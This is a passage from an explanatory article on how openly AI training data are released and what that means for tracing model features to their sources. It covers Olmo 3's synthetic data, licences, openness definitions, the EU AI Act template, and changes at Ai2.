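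If a developer filtered only the public copy of its training data, the release would lack text that the model had learned from, and researchers would have the same problems as with the smaller Pile. Filtering before training doesn't interfere with tracing, because the model is never trained on the removed documents.

### Competition and licences

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 does not disclose how the company built its dataset, citing competition and safety. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because a company that wants to keep a commercial secret can nearly always find a safety argument too. But the details of a dataset do have commercial value. Ai2 trained many small models just to choose the proportions of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and competitors can now copy the result for free.

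Licences on model-written text are a less obvious obstacle. Ai2 wanted to use SwallowMath, a public dataset of mathematics web pages rewritten by a Llama model, but Llama's licence restricts how people can use its output. Ai2 therefore used the same prompt to rewrite similar pages with Alibaba's Qwen3, and called the result CraneMath. In short training tests, CraneMath raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for SwallowMath.

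The substitute for a similar coding dataset raised scores on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and caught up only when the team used more than twice as much of it. A developer that wants to publish everything may therefore have to accept weaker substitutes or do extra work to match the originals.

### When another model wrote the training text

Changing from Llama to Qwen3 solved Ai2's licensing problem but did not help with tracing, because both models' pretraining data are private. By Ettinger and colleagues' labels, 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix (58%) are synthetic. The share is 53% if the 5 billion tokens made by filling templates with questions from existing tests are not counted as synthetic.

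| Kind of synthetic text | Tokens in the midtraining mix |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 billion |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 billion |
| Python code | 10.0 billion |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 billion |
| Instructions and answers | 6.1 billion |

The pretraining mix has no sources labelled synthetic, so labelled synthetic text makes up only about 1% of all the text the base model was trained on. The true share of synthetic text must be higher, because Ai2's web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and an unknown number of them were written by language models.

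The proportions are reversed in post-training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated about 78% of the 2.27 million answers used for supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. DeepSeek R1 generated another 12%. Both models have open weights but private training data.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in Olmo 3 Think that represents the moment when a solution goes wrong and has to be restarted. They trace it to several thousand answers by QwQ-32B, delete those answers, retrain, and find that the feature no longer forms. This would show which documents gave Olmo 3 the feature, but only Alibaba could investigate why QwQ-32B writes that way, including whether it learned the habit from mathematics forums, other models or its own reinforcement learning.

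Rewritten text is easier to trace than text that a model wrote without a source. For example, when GPT-4o mini made quiz questions from Reddit threads, the facts may have come from the threads and the wording from the model. Researchers could separate the two influences by having different models rewrite the same pages and training a small model on each version. SwallowMath and CraneMath are close to such a pair, but they differ in size as well as in the rewriting model.

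### What official definitions of openness require

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That information includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed them, and where to get any parts that are public or for sale. The developer may withhold data that it can't legally share and doesn't have to release intermediate checkpoints.

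A substantially equivalent system is enough for many purposes, but not for tracing, because two models trained on similar text can have similar abilities and still have learned a particular feature from different documents. A list of public sources would let researchers search part of the corpus, as long as the links still worked, but it need not include the order of the training batches.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training content, even if they release the model openly. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025, mainly to help copyright holders and others protect their rights. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and any models that generated synthetic data for them. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most text, usually the top 10%.

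Developers only have to tick a range for the total amount of text, and one range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Pythia and Olmo 3 would both fall within it, although Olmo 3 was trained on nearly 20 times as much text. The list of domains could show that a company had collected text from a certain newspaper, but not which articles it used or how many times the model was trained on them. A researcher could use the summary to choose a better stand-in corpus, but not to do any of the tracing described so far. The Open Source AI Definition would allow some of that tracing, depending on how much of the data the developer was free to share.

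### Ai2 after Olmo 3

Much of this research depends on Olmo, so changes at Ai2 affect the whole field. In March 2026 the institute announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Microsoft then hired him along with Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and Sophie Lebrecht, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. In *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*, GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at the company. Ettinger and colleagues list six of them among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3.

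Nathan Lambert, another core contributor, left separately. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he wrote that fully open recipes for post-training had hardly ever lagged so badly, and that the gap was still growing.

The departures raised doubts about whether Ai2 would keep training large models from scratch. Bill Hilf, the chair of its board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the technology giants was the best use of donations. Ai2's main funder had also switched from providing an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals. An Ai2 spokesperson told GeekWire the mission had not changed, and pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

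Ai2's releases since then settle the question for small models. Ai2 pretrained all five Olmicro models itself, using about as much text for the largest as for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Olmicro was the first of four releases planned for one week. The next day, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a research agent with 4 billion parameters.

A larger Olmo is less certain. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, training software for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ai2's *OMAI compute now live* also mentions work on the next generations of models. The software suggests that Ai2 has not given up on large models, but neither announcement introduces a successor to Olmo 3 32B.

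### The gap between open models and leading ones

Olmo 3 32B has a much more detailed release than most fully open models, though Apertus and K2-V2 are larger, at 70 billion parameters each. It performs fairly well against Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from 2025. Olmo 3.1 Think, a version with more reinforcement learning, scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, ahead of Qwen's 70.9, but it trailed on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3) and a set of programming problems (83.3 to 90.2). The leading models at the end of 2026 are far more capable than either, and their developers don't publish their sizes.

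How much this gap matters depends on the finding. The link between repetition in the text and induction heads may well be general, because it held in every size of Pythia that Chen and colleagues retrained. Exact numbers are less likely to apply to other models. The co-occurrence threshold that Merullo and colleagues found was more than twice as high in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo as in the 7-billion-parameter one, so the threshold for a leading model could be lower still.

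The kind of document that most influences a model's answers can also change with the model's size. In Anthropic's study of influence, the most influential passages for the smallest model shared words with its answer, while those for the largest shared its theme. Results from Pythia may therefore understate how abstract the influences on a large model can be. Olmo 3 32B is within the range of sizes in that study, so it is a better guide, but few laboratories can afford to retrain it.

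Of the results from open models, those about post-training are the least likely to apply to leading developers' models. Ai2 ran the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think for an extra 21 days on 224 chips and stopped for lack of computing power while the scores were still rising. Leading developers can train for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. If their models form features during that training, such as ones for keeping track of a software project over several days, Olmo 3 may have no such features to trace.
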